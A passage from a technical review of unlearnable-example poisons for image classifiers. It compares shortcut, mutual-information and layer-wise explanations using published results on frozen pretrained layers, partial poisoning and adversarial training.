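A theorem from information theory seems to support the depth account. The data-processing inequality states that deterministic processing cannot increase mutual information, so for any feature extractor g,

I(g(X), g(X')) ≤ I(X, X').

Each layer of a network can preserve or lose information in its input about the relationship between clean and poisoned images, but it cannot restore information that earlier layers lost.

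The inequality doesn't determine how much information is lost, which can range from none in a network of a hundred reversible layers to all of it in a single layer that outputs zero for every image. It also doesn't rank different networks. ResNet-152 is a separate network with its own weights, not a trained ResNet-18 with 134 extra layers on top, so it could preserve more information than ResNet-18. The inequality doesn't predict the MI gap either, since a deeper network may discard detail from clean images as well.

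The published estimates rise where the inequality allows only a fall. For EM, the estimate is 0.6310 for raw pixels, 0.6396 for the two-layer network, 0.6865 for VGG-11 and 0.6400 for ResNet-18. The VGG-11 estimate is also higher than the 0.6682 obtained by comparing clean pixels with themselves. Such increases are possible with sliced mutual information, though not with ordinary mutual information.

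These rises don't show in the MI gap because it subtracts a different clean baseline for each architecture. The baselines run from 0.6682 for the linear model to 0.7583 for VGG-11, then drop to 0.7122 for ResNet-18. The gaps may still be a useful index of how poisoning changes a network's features, but they don't measure how much information is lost between the pixels and the final layer.

### Why linear victims keep some accuracy

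Zhu and colleagues use linear models to argue against the shortcut account. They reason that if poisons worked merely as linear shortcuts, they should harm a linear model as badly as a deep network. But linear classifiers trained on the four poisons keep between 32.09% and 36.60% accuracy, while deep networks fall to as little as 10%.

The linear victim models may never have learned the shortcut. When Zhu and colleagues measured separability, they trained linear classifiers without random crops or flips. According to their general description of the CIFAR-10 set-up, they trained the victim models with both. They pad each image by 4 pixels on every side, crop a random 32-by-32 square, and flip it horizontally half the time. This gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions of each image, only one of which has the noise in its original position.

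The effect on a linear classifier can be large. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image carrying class-wide random noise, a perfectly aligned template gives a signal of 3.02 against a standard deviation of 0.87, or about 3.5 standard deviations. To respond to all 162 versions, a simple template has to average them, which reduces the signal by a factor of 162. The standard deviation hardly changes, because the template's response to a uniform grey picture depends only on the sum of its entries, which stays almost the same when the template is moved or mirrored. The signal is then only about 0.02 standard deviations, so the pattern is nearly useless to this template even though the stored images are easy to separate.

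EM and the other three poisons are not made of independent random pixels, so their signals may survive better. But Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that standard crops and flips can easily break the linear separability of poisoned data, and that linear detection, which flags a dataset when a linear model fits it suspiciously well, fails under these conditions. The 32.09% that remains under EM is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a linear model does take a shortcut.

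The victim's training accuracy on the cropped and flipped poisoned images is missing. If it is low, the model could not fit the noise, and its clean accuracy is not evidence against the shortcut explanation. If it is close to 100%, the model fit the noise and still kept some ability to classify clean images. Training the same linear victims without crops and flips would test this even more directly.

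A linear model that has learned to rely on the noise might still keep some accuracy on clean images, because its scores add the contributions of the image and the noise. Without the noise, the image's contribution remains. It may be small, but the model picks the class with the highest score by any margin, so small weights on useful patterns can still give correct answers. The learned noise template interferes only to the extent that it happens to overlap with the clean image. In a deep network, later layers can discard image content that the noise has made unnecessary, and the final layer can't recover it. A shortcut could therefore damage a deep network more than a linear model.

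The objection by Zhu and colleagues still holds in part, because a high separability score for the stored images does not determine clean accuracy. EM images are over 99% separable, yet the linear victim trained on them has a clean accuracy of about 32%. Any shortcut account has to specify which patterns a given network can use under a given training procedure.

### Poisons that spare shallow networks

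Zhu and colleagues also tested other poisons on small networks, with the following clean test accuracies.

| Training data | Two-layer | Three-layer | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.15% | 62.12% | 80.68% | 94.45% | 90.92% |
| AR | 56.75% | 62.02% | 73.33% | 17.41% | 24.16% |
| AP | 55.78% | 61.03% | 31.38% | 11.21% | 24.21% |
| TUE | 48.75% | 56.55% | 28.37% | 11.25% | 35.54% |
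| SEM | 50.79% | 54.44% | 22.94% | 14.78% | 25.52% |
| NTGA | 39.34% | 44.81% | 44.06% | 23.11% | 43.55% |
| GUE | 22.08% | 16.97% | 13.30% | 12.04% | 17.72% |

AR and AP barely affect the two fully connected networks, in AR's case probably because its pattern suits convolution. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed this by setting the weights of a small network by hand. The network applies ten 3-by-3 filters, one for each class, takes each filter's largest response anywhere in the image, and subtracts it from 1. The filter for the correct class returns zero everywhere, so that class scores 1 and the others score lower. Without any training, the network correctly classified 5,000 noise patterns from each of the ten classes.

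Because the filters slide over the whole image, they can detect AR noise wherever a crop has moved it. A fully connected network has separate weights for every position, so it would need to learn the same relation separately at each one. But convolution is neither sufficient nor necessary for AR to work well. LeNet-5 is convolutional and loses only about seven points of accuracy, while ViT-Base has no stack of convolutional layers and falls to 24.16% accuracy.

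A 2023 result complicates this explanation. Zhu and colleagues trained a fully connected two-layer network that fitted 96.75% of AR-poisoned training images, compared with 57.33% of clean ones, so it must have used the noise. If the 2026 two-layer network also learned the noise, it did so without becoming worse at classifying clean images, which the shortcut account does not predict. But the two networks may have differed in width or training, so the 2026 network may never have fitted the noise. Its training accuracy would again show whether it did.

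Shallow networks may resist AP for a different reason. AP noise consists of features that a trained ResNet-18 uses to recognise classes, and a network with two or three fully connected layers may not detect them. This is another confound in the depth comparison, because Zhu and colleagues generated most of the poisons with a ResNet-18, and the shallow victims differ most from that network. Making AP noise with a three-layer network and training another three-layer network on the poisoned data would show how much of the resistance comes from this mismatch.

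The mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues made NTGA noise with fully connected networks, but it leaves the three-layer network with 44.81% accuracy and ResNet-18 with only 23.11%. They made MI-UE with a ResNet-18, and it lowers a three-layer network's accuracy almost to chance.

Linear separability scores do not predict how much a poison harms shallow networks. TUE and GUE are both almost perfectly separable, yet the three-layer network reaches 56.55% accuracy on TUE and only 16.97% on GUE. The shortcut account could explain the difference if GUE noise survived crops and flips better. The 2023 paper contains a hint of this for TUE, as its two-layer network fitted only 78.85% of TUE images but more than 99% of EM images, and EM harms shallow networks much more than TUE does.

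The mutual information account predicts that AR and AP should have MI gaps no larger than that of random noise in a three-layer network, and large gaps in a ResNet-18. The depth tables cover only EM, REM, GUE and MI-UE, so they omit the two poisons that would test this best. A large MI gap for AR in the three-layer network, which AR does not harm, would be strong evidence against the account.

The accounts based on within-class covariance and feature collapse lead to a similar prediction. The two-layer network from 2023 fitted little more than half of the clean training images, so features within each class should stay spread out on clean data. If tight clusters cause the harm, EM and MI-UE should make those features cluster tightly, while AR and AP should leave them about as spread out as on clean data. A two-layer network suits this test better than a ResNet-18, which develops tight clusters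 on clean data too.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest making NTGA's perturbations less linearly separable, so that unauthorised users cannot detect or exploit the pattern. AR noise is already less linearly separable, but the three-layer network's accuracy is 17 points higher with AR than with NTGA. If the lower separability and the higher accuracy are connected, a poison that is harder for simple models to detect may also be less able to stop them from learning.

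## Early and late layers of one network

To find where in a network a poison takes effect, some researchers have worked within one architecture, because a shallow network and a deep one differ in every layer. They freeze, replace or slow down some layers while training the rest on poisoned images. Most of their results suggest that the poison takes effect in the early layers, which respond to edges, colours and textures.

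### Image content first, then noise

In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and tracked its accuracy. For about the first three passes through the data, accuracy rose on both the poisoned training images and the clean test images. Training accuracy then climbed steeply while test accuracy fell. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-50 and a wide ResNet (a version with more channels per layer). The network therefore learns some image content before it comes to rely on the added noise.

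In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) observed a similar turn in a much simpler model, a linear classifier with 12 inputs and ten classes. When they trained it on artificial data with an added shortcut, its weights first moved towards the best solution and then drifted away.

To find out which layers matter, Dang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean data to 92.41% accuracy. They copied its first two residual blocks (groups of layers) into a new network with otherwise random weights, froze them, and trained the rest on poisoned images. They did the same with the last two blocks in another new network. The network with clean early blocks did better on clean test images, and VGG-16 and the wide ResNet showed the same pattern. Dang and colleagues conclude that early layers affected by the noise pass on harmful activations, which disrupt even later layers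 that came from a clean network.

The experiment shows that early layers can build a shortcut for the whole network, but an unmodified network might still build it elsewhere. Early layers trained in front of fixed later ones can learn to turn the noise on frog images into activations that the later layers classify as a frog, whereas later layers trained behind fixed early ones can use only the noise that the early layers pass on.

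### Slowing down the early layers

Dang and colleagues tested their causal claim by changing the learning rate layer by layer, a method they call progressive staged training. After each pass through the data, they take the activations of the last hidden layer for 1,000 poisoned images and draw them on a plane with t-SNE, a technique that places similar images close together. If the classes form clusters that are too tight and too far apart, they restore the weights from the previous pass. They then multiply the learning rate of layer i, in a network of l layers, by

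αᵢ = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(i/(βτ) − l)),

where τ counts the alarms so far and β sets how many layers each alarm affects. For CIFAR-10 they use β = 0.5, and the printed algorithm then allows only one alarm. In a 20-layer network, α is 0.02 at layer 8, 0.5 at layer 10 and 0.98 at layer 12. Roughly the first half of the network stops learning and the second half continues as before.

The table shows clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column averages six architectures.

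| Training data | ResNet-18, normal training | ResNet-18, staged training | Six networks, staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.41% | 82.43% | 78.55% |
| AP | 6.82% | 82.48% | 65.56% |
| REM | 21.86% | 82.11% | 61.74% |
| AR | 18.43% | 82.11% | 72.93% |
| EM | 19.93% | 58.63% | 63.43% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 21.71% | 53.25% | 54.19% |
| Synthetic patches | 13.67% | 42.73% | 44.23% |

Staged training lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean data by ten points, but AP, REM and AR then cause negligible further damage. Early stopping alone probably could not achieve this. The peak accuracies that Zhu and colleagues recorded in 2023 for AR and EM during normal training were well below the staged results, although the two papers used different training recipes. Dang and colleagues also switched a network back to normal training after the alarm, and it soon started learning the noise again.

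These results support the claim that the early layers cause much of the failure, but the experiments lack a control in which the late layers slow down at the same alarm. The benefit is also uneven. One wide ResNet trained on EM reached only 37.43%. The paper's tables are inconsistent for One-Pixel Shortcut, with 53.25% in one place and 81.75% in another.

Another experiment used staged training when generating the noise. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on EM noise made this way reached 91.57% accuracy, so the noise had almost stopped working as a poison. This result is expected if EM works mainly through early layers that are free to learn. But REM noise made the same way still held accuracy down to 35.22%. The work dates from 2023, before anyone had designed poisons specifically to get past frozen early layers.

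### What frozen early layers let through

A victim who starts from a pretrained network can freeze its early layers from the start of training. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) did this with a ResNet-18, which they treated as four blocks. In the standard ResNet-18, the first two blocks hold only about 6% of the weights. The table gives clean CIFAR-10 accuracy after training the remaining layers on each dataset.

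| Training data | No pretraining, nothing frozen | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen | Blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Block 1 frozen | Block 4 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40% | 90.54% | 93.42% | 95.21% | 94.11% |
| EM | 18.47% | 64.93% | 43.15% | 55.48% | 42.26% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 67.12% | 14.57% | 29.34% | 26.39% |
| REM | 17.25% | 45.76% | 24.83% | 29.38% | 29.87% |
| AR | 13.91% | 79.27% | 12.41% | 33.61% | 14.33% |

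Freezing the two early blocks protects the network far better than freezing the two late ones, although the late blocks contain almost all the weights. Freezing the early blocks slightly lowers accuracy on clean data, so a generally better network cannot explain the protection. With AR, accuracy is 79.27% when both early blocks are frozen, but 33.61% when only block 1 is frozen and 14.59% when only block 2 is. One trainable early block is apparently enough to learn most of the noise. REM fits the pattern less well, since freezing the first block or the last makes almost no difference.

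The first column is an imperfect baseline because its network, unlike the others, has no pretraining and no frozen layers. Comparing early with late blocks avoids this problem.

Wang and colleagues then measured how far the noise travels. At each layer they compared the features of a clean image, Φ(x), with those of its poisoned version, using cosine similarity and what they call the perturbation transfer rate,

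‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖.

In a network trained from scratch on poisoned images, similarity fell and the transfer rate rose with depth. In a pretrained network with frozen early layers, similarity stayed above 0.98 through the first two blocks, and the transfer rate was low from the first layers onwards.

The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it looks because a cosine of 0.98 corresponds to a change of about 20% perpendicular to the original features. A full-strength perturbation changes a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image by about 6%, so the noise could have tripled in relative size without lowering the similarity below 0.98. The transfer rate is more informative because it measures the size of the change directly.

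These measurements also suggest that networks learn to amplify noise, rather than amplifying it just because they are deep. The two networks have the same number of layers, but the noise grows steadily only in the one whose early layers trained on it.

### Low frequencies and a stronger filter

Wang and colleagues explain the filtering in terms of spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across a picture, such as broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies describe fine texture. A small perturbation δ changes a layer's features by approximately ∇Φ(x)·δ, so the noise has an effect only if it lines up with patterns the layer is sensitive to. They found that photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while the poisons have relatively more at middle and high ones. They argue that layers pretrained on photographs respond mainly to low frequencies and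 so hardly react to the noise.

The spectra show only that the noise differs from photographs. Photographs contain so little high-frequency energy that almost any faint noise has a larger share of it. Testing the filter itself would require feeding the frozen layers perturbations of equal size at different frequencies and comparing the transfer rates.

In the validating experiment, Wang and colleagues instead try to strengthen the filter. During pretraining, they attach small extra classifiers to several early layers and add the classifiers' losses, multiplied by λ, to the usual loss. This trains the early layers to produce features that already distinguish the classes of the pretraining data. If such layers filter out noise unrelated to image content, a larger λ should weaken the poisons. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for networks pretrained on CIFAR-100, with the first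 convolution and first block frozen.

| Poison | Ordinary pretraining | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 57.71% | 66.47% | 72.04% | 74.36% | 80.57% |
| NTGA | 61.33% | 68.92% | 69.66% | 75.09% | 77.23% |
| REM | 52.48% | 54.15% | 56.23% | 63.74% | 66.78% |
| AR | 53.65% | 63.88% | 66.91% | 72.41% | 73.12% |

Accuracy rises at every step for all four poisons, as the explanation predicts. But the comparison has no results for clean training data, so part of the rise could come from pretrained features that suit CIFAR-10 better. It also does not test the role of frequency, because the extra classifiers reward information about the class at any frequency.

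Some faint noise still works when some of the victim's layers are frozen. Wang and colleagues made some of the noise using a pretrained stand-in network with its first convolution and first block frozen. A victim with the same pretrained weights and two frozen blocks then reached only 28.19% accuracy. With different pretrained weights, accuracy rose to 45% or more, so this noise depended on particular weights.

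Their own poison, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), transfers better. It trains the stand-in so that the correlations between early-layer channels stay close to those of a frozen reference network that sees clean images. The noise therefore has to work on a network whose early layers behave much as they would on clean images. On an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with frozen early layers, SSC left 32.96% accuracy, compared with 65.19% for EM. Early layers can therefore block one kind of noise while letting through another of the same maximum size.

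### A path from picture to label

In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) let every layer of a pretrained network, including the early ones, learn from the poisoned images. Most poisons still lost much of their effect on CIFAR-10.

| Training data | ResNet-18 from scratch | Pretrained ResNet-18 | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10% | 86.48% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% | 85.68% |
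| REM | 15.18% | 74.46% | 85.06% |
| EM | 16.42% | 61.82% | 57.54% |
| Synthetic patches | 13.54% | 54.20% | 65.00% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% | 71.42% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 14.82% |

TUE is among the most damaging poisons for a network trained from scratch, but it lowers the pretrained networks' accuracy by only about a point. GUE still greatly reduces the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18, though not the ResNet-50. The synthetic patches are hard to reconcile with the frequency explanation, because they also lose much of their effect even though their 8-by-8-pixel squares form a coarse pattern with plenty of low-frequency energy.

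Some of the accuracy that a pretrained network keeps after poisoning comes from its pretraining rather than from the poisoned images. Li and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-18 reached 67.57% accuracy when trained further on only 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set. It was less accurate when trained on the full set of 50,000 EM images.

When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones step by step, accuracy fell steadily. They also froze one block of the pretrained network at a time. With several poisons, accuracy rose when they froze block 1 or 2 and fell when they froze block 3 or 4. With GUE, accuracy rose sharply when they froze block 1. They compared these results with a pretrained network that had nothing frozen, a baseline missing from Wang and colleagues' table. The results again point to the early blocks.

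Li and colleagues' explanation is that a pretrained network already has useful image features, and fitting the labels through them may be as easy as fitting them through the noise. In ordinary training, the network starts without such features, so the noise offers the easiest way to reduce the loss. Consistent with this explanation, a randomly initialised network's weights change little during training on EM images, while a pretrained network's weights change about as much as they would on clean images. The pretrained network's training and test accuracy also rise together.

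They tested the explanation with BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets), a poison whose noise conflicts with the image content. Each class j has its own noise pattern δⱼ. The poisoner first trains a pretrained stand-in network to correctly classify images of class i that carry δᵢ, then puts δⱼ on those same images and adjusts it until the network classifies them as j. Ship noise must therefore make the network classify even a picture of a frog as a ship. EM's frog noise only has to help the network classify frog pictures as frogs, which it may already do without the noise.

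BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. EM noise regenerated with a pretrained surrogate model still left accuracy at 59.84%, so knowledge of pretrained weights does not explain the difference. A pretrained network can therefore still learn a shortcut if the noise is strong enough to outweigh the image content. Pretraining protects the network against weaker noise by helping that content compete with it.

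The evidence for the mismatched labels themselves is less clear, because BAIT also uses one noise pattern for a whole class, which is especially easy to learn. The choice of wrong label seems to matter. Accuracy was 23.68% when the poisoner used only the most easily confused class as the target, and 14.40% when training went on to random and then very dissimilar classes. But the stronger version also had more training, so it would be fairer to compare the two after equal amounts of training.

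### Sharpness-aware learnability

Ye and colleagues look for the poison in the weights, by asking how much each layer's weights still affect the training loss. For the weights θₗ of layer l after t passes through the data, they define sharpness-aware learnability (SAL) as

SAL(θₗ, ε, t) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of |L(θₗ + v) − L(θₗ)|,

where L is the loss on the training set and all other layers stay fixed. They search for the most influential change v of length at most 0.05. If the loss has a slope of 2 in the steepest direction, such a step changes it by about 0.1. If the slope is 0.02, the change is about 0.001. In the flat case, Ye and colleagues reason, further updates achieve almost nothing, so the layer has stopped learning.

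They calculated SAL for every layer of a ResNet-18 throughout training. On clean CIFAR-10, a few layers kept relatively high values. On most poisons, nearly all layers had low values that fell further as training went on. Their analysis does not single out early or late layers, so it adds little evidence about where the effect is concentrated. It does suggest that the effect is widespread across layers once the network has fitted the noise.

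The loss can also be flat because training has succeeded, since small changes to the weights have little effect near a minimum. Low SAL would then mean that the network has learned the noise quickly. Comparing clean and poisoned networks at the same training loss would distinguish between the two interpretations.

Ye and colleagues summarise a whole network by counting its learnable weights, defined as those above a threshold set from clean training. Their unlearnable distance is the average count for a poisoned network divided by the count for a clean one, so a value well below 1 means few weights are still learning. The table includes DeepConfuse, the older generator-based poison.

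| Poison | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Distance | ImageNet subset accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 11.98% | 0.157 | 3.30% | 1.430 |
| EM | 26.52% | 0.187 | 1.20% | 0.011 |
| DeepConfuse | 18.51% | 0.301 | 5.00% | 1.828 |
| Synthetic patches | 10.23% | 0.343 | 4.40% | 1.796 |
| REM | 30.26% | 0.464 | 4.90% | 1.280 |
| AP | 29.85% | 1.639 | 1.20% | 2.269 |

AP is the exception on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues argue that its adversarial noise keeps the network learning the wrong features, so they do not count it as truly unlearnable. Retraining the last layer likewise showed that AP leaves behind useful features.

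The ImageNet results make it hard to treat AP as a special case, because five of the six poisons have distances above 1 although all six reduce accuracy to 5% or less. If low SAL were the reason poisoned networks fail, networks with more learnable weights than a clean one should not do so badly. Ye and colleagues conclude that unlearnability and test accuracy are different things. Their measure explains the loss of accuracy for most of the CIFAR-10 results but not for AP, and on ImageNet it fails for almost every poison.

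### Several tasks at once

In the same paper, Ye and colleagues also found a setting in which poisons hardly work. They trained networks on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs with labels for many tasks, using one shared ResNet to classify scenes, estimate depth, find key points and divide the image into regions. Performance stayed close to that of clean training, with differences about as small as those caused by random noise. Even scene classification was largely unaffected, although the noise of the tested poisons is easy to separate by class.

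Ye and colleagues attribute this to conflict between tasks, because the same weights would have to become unlearnable for every loss at once. Their own results complicate that explanation, since EM noise made for two closely related tasks, object and scene classification, also failed. They suggest that the perturbations may simply be fragile.

The evidence from early layers also suggests that the depth loss may help the network learn scene labels from image content. Estimating depth requires information about each part of the picture, so the depth loss pushes the shared early layers to keep responding to that content, much as pretraining does. To test this, researchers could freeze the shared layers after multi-task training on poisoned images and measure how far the noise travels through them.

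Poisons made for one classification task failed on Taskonomy, but noise designed for several tasks together can succeed. *MTL-UE* reports effective poisoning across four multi-task datasets, five network types and five ways of weighting the tasks. One of the datasets, CelebA, has 40 yes-or-no attributes for each face. The method also supports tasks that require a prediction for every pixel.

### Layer measurements that are missing

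The accounts based on mutual information, within-class covariance and feature collapse describe the features that reach the final layer of a trained network. Those features depend on all the earlier layers, so tight clusters or low information in them may result from a shortcut that formed in the early layers. The experiments with frozen layers give the best evidence that shortcuts often form there.

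The missing measurement is the mutual information I(Zₗ, Z'ₗ) between the clean features Zₗ and the poisoned features Z'ₗ after each block l of a single network. The published estimates from Zhu and colleagues instead compare whole networks, using each network's final features. Wang and colleagues' cosine similarity cannot replace the block-by-block measurement, because it can fall without any loss of information about individual images. For example, it would fall if a network added the same large vector to the features of every poisoned frog image.

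The closest work to a layer-by-layer measurement of covariance is by Dang and colleagues, who drew t-SNE maps at two intermediate points of a ResNet-18 and saw clusters form there during poisoned training. But t-SNE does not preserve distances, so these maps cannot replace a measurement of within-class covariance. It would be useful to divide the spread within classes by the distance between class means after every block, and to repeat this from the first epoch to the last.

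Wang and colleagues' frozen networks would suit both measurements. With AR noise, their accuracies range from 12.41% to 79.27%, although they share the same architecture, poisoned images and number of final features. If loss of information causes the failure, I(Zₗ, Z'ₗ) should fall in the early blocks when those blocks are trained, and stay high to the end when they are frozen. If it falls only after test accuracy has collapsed, the loss of information is a symptom of the failure.

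## Partial poisoning, adversarial training and compression

An account of why poisoning works should also explain what weakens it. Many poisons do less damage when pretrained early layers are frozen, part of the data is left clean, the model is trained against worst-case perturbations, or the images are compressed. None of these changes how the poisoner makes the noise, so they are a useful test of the accounts.

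### Leaving part of the data clean

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on different mixes of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images. With EM noise on half of the training images, the network still classified 89.45% of clean test images correctly. With noise on 90% of them, accuracy was 70.37%. It dropped to about 25% only when all the training images carried noise.

Their explanation is that poisoned images contribute almost nothing, so the network performs about as well as if it had been trained on the clean part alone. The table compares networks trained on the mixtures with controls trained only on the clean part.

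| Poison | Half poisoned | Clean half alone | Nine tenths poisoned | Clean tenth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 89.45% | 88.59% | 70.37% | 69.36% |
| REM | 89.03% | 81.87% | 74.86% | 70.05% |
| Synthetic patches | 88.74% | 87.99% | 74.30% | 71.12% |
| PIL | 89.73% | 87.69% | 74.81% | 68.78% |
| AP (targeted) | 89.79% | 88.12% | 80.40% | 71.08% |

The control networks are trained without poisons, so the five numbers in each control column should be the same. The controls for the clean half range from 81.87% to 88.59%, so a difference of one or two points is probably chance. The controls for the clean tenth vary less. Compared with them, EM images add about one point and AP images add nine.

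Training on a mixture of nine tenths AR-poisoned data and one tenth clean data also gives higher accuracy, 79.55%, than training on the clean tenth alone. Networks trained on AP or AR data still learn useful features, and the clean tenth of a mixture can train the final layer to use them. NTGA doesn't fit this pattern, because networks trained on its data also learn useful features but accuracy on the mixture reaches only 71.49%.

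Liu and colleagues support their explanation with a short derivation. Let α be the poisoned share of the data, η the learning rate, and g_c and g_u the average gradients of the loss on clean and poisoned images. For a small step of gradient descent, the loss on the clean images changes by

−η [ (1 − α) ‖g_c‖² + α g_c·g_u ].

If the two gradients are orthogonal, the second term is zero and the clean images train the network as if the poisoned ones were absent.

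The gradients are not orthogonal at the start of training, though. Liu and colleagues measured cosine similarities above 0.6 at that stage. If the gradients are equally long, the similarity is 0.5 and α is 0.9, the poisoned images contribute 0.45 to the bracket and the clean images 0.1, so most of the useful part of the update would come from the poisoned images. The measurements also come from networks trained only on poisoned data, and the gradients may differ in a network trained on clean images too.

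A shortcut can also explain the orthogonal gradients. Once the network has learned the noise, poisoned images produce almost no gradient, so the network learns the rest mostly from the clean images. This does not hold for Zhang and colleagues' Bayes-error poison, where training on a mixture of clean and poisoned images gave worse results than training on the clean half alone.

Whether a poison works when applied to only part of a dataset depends on the definition of success. Yu and colleagues describe their synthetic patches as still effective when only some of the data carry them, although accuracy stays high in Liu and colleagues' mixtures of poisoned and clean data. Liu and colleagues prefer to call data unlearnable if they add nothing to what the victim model learns from the rest. In their tests, EM nearly meets that standard and AP does not.

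### Poisoning one whole class

Someone who uploads selfies can perturb only their own pictures, which may form a whole class in a face-recognition dataset. In 2026 Zhu and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to every training image of planes in CIFAR-10 and leaving the other nine classes clean. With EM noise, accuracy on clean planes fell from 95.9% to 2.2%, while average accuracy on the other classes was 95.4%, slightly above the 94.3% from clean training. The other poisons had similar effects, with accuracy on planes between 0.0% and 4.0%.

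The planes make up a tenth of the training set. When Liu and colleagues added EM noise to a random tenth of the images instead, the network's accuracy was 92.70%, no worse than with clean data. The harm therefore depends on both how many images carry the noise and which ones.

The shortcut account predicts both results. When the noise is spread over all classes, each class still has clean images, which the network can fit only by using their content. When every plane carries noise and no other image does, the network can separate planes from the other classes by the noise alone. It therefore assigns a clean plane to one of the other nine classes. This also explains why accuracy on planes falls well below the 10% expected from guessing. A shortcut cannot cause such a drop as easily when every class carries noise.

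However, a network that had never seen a plane would also score 0% on planes, so the result is equally consistent with the simpler idea that the network learns nothing from poisoned images. Adding the plane noise to clean pictures of ships would distinguish the two explanations, since only a network that had learned the shortcut would classify the ships as planes. Random noise, which the published comparison leaves out, would be another good test. Noise drawn separately for each image is harmless when added to every class, but if it is added only to planes, the grainy texture itself identifies the class. If the shortcut account is right, random noise would then act as a poison.

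CIFAR-100 is a harder case, since each class holds only 1% of the training images. EM lowered the accuracy of the poisoned class from 88% to 8%, but AR left it at 90% and GUE at 86%. The AR and GUE noise still identified the class, so the network could have used it as a shortcut but did not. AR may have failed because networks learn its noise late. By then, the network may already have fitted the class's 500 images through their content, leaving little gradient for learning the noise. No similar measurement of learning speed exists for GUE, whose noise is almost perfectly separable on CIFAR-10.

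On the ImageNet subset, poisoning one class with MI-UE reduced that class's accuracy from 92% to 16% and the average accuracy of the other 99 classes from 80.31% to 72.61%. Neither explanation predicts the drop in the other classes.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, explained why adversarial training should undo a poison. If no perturbation changes any colour value by more than ε, then for every classifier f

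clean loss of f ≤ average over poisoned images x' of the maximum of L( f(x' + a), y ) over all a with ‖a‖∞ ≤ ε.

The poisoned image is x' = x + δ, and δ is within the limit, so a = −δ is one of the changes allowed in the maximum. Adding it to x' gives back the clean image x, so the worst loss near x' is at least as high as the loss on x. Averaging over all images gives the bound. Unlike the bound based on mutual information, this one needs no assumption about how features are distributed.

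The guarantee no longer holds if the victim trains against perturbations smaller than the poisoner's, because the clean image may then lie outside the range searched during training. If the victim trains against much larger perturbations, the bound still holds but can be too loose to be useful. Even when the victim's and poisoner's limits match, the bound ensures low clean loss only if the network achieves low worst-case loss on the poisoned data, which is much harder than achieving low loss in ordinary training.

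Tao and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and Gaussian features with standard deviation 1. One robust feature has mean y. Each of d weak features has mean ηy, where η is small, and the poisoner can shift each weak feature by 2η. Shifting the weak features towards the wrong class changes their means to −ηy, and shifting them towards the correct class changes their means to 3ηy.

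With η = 0.01 and 40,000 weak features, the best classifier for clean data has 98.7% accuracy on that data. The classifier learned from features shifted the wrong way has only 9.0% accuracy on clean data, and the one learned from strengthened features has 98.4%. In this model, strengthening never lowers accuracy by more than about 3.5 points, however many weak features there are. The model therefore describes AP, which adds features of another class, much better than EM, which adds a signal for the correct class and lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy by seventy points. The model could reproduce EM's effect only if the added signal were much larger compared with the original features.

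Adversarial training helps in both cases. When the weak features point the wrong way, an adversary who can shift them by 2η can reverse them, so the best robust linear classifier ignores them and relies on the robust feature alone. It classifies 84.1% of clean data correctly, far above 9.0% but below the 98.7% possible without poison. When the weak features are strengthened, the adversary cancels what the poisoner added, and the classifier is close to the best one for clean data.

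The victim's limit strongly affected the outcome in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 experiments. The table shows a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The poisoner's limit is 8/255 for every method except AR, which has a limit on total size instead.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Victim's limit 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
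| EM | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| AP | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| AR | 17.41% | 92.45% | 89.81% | 87.09% | 84.54% |
| SEM | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

The bound applies only to the last column, and even there it does not apply to AR, because individual values in an AR perturbation can exceed 8/255. AR and EM still lose their effect at smaller radii, AR at 2/255 and EM at 4/255. MI-UE still lowers accuracy by 14.5 points at 8/255. This is consistent with the bound, because the network's worst-case loss on those images may be high.

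The shortcut account explains why poisoning survives adversarial training better when the poisoner's limit, ε, is larger. A template matching the class-wide ±ε pattern discussed earlier gains dε², or 3.02 for CIFAR-10. An adversary who can change each value by r reduces this gain to dε(ε − r), which is 2.27 at r = 2/255, 1.51 at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. A well-made shortcut could therefore survive until r is nearly ε, as MI-UE partly does. This calculation does not explain why AR and EM fail at much smaller r. EM's noise was made to fit an ordinary network, so it may be of little use to one that has to withstand perturbations.

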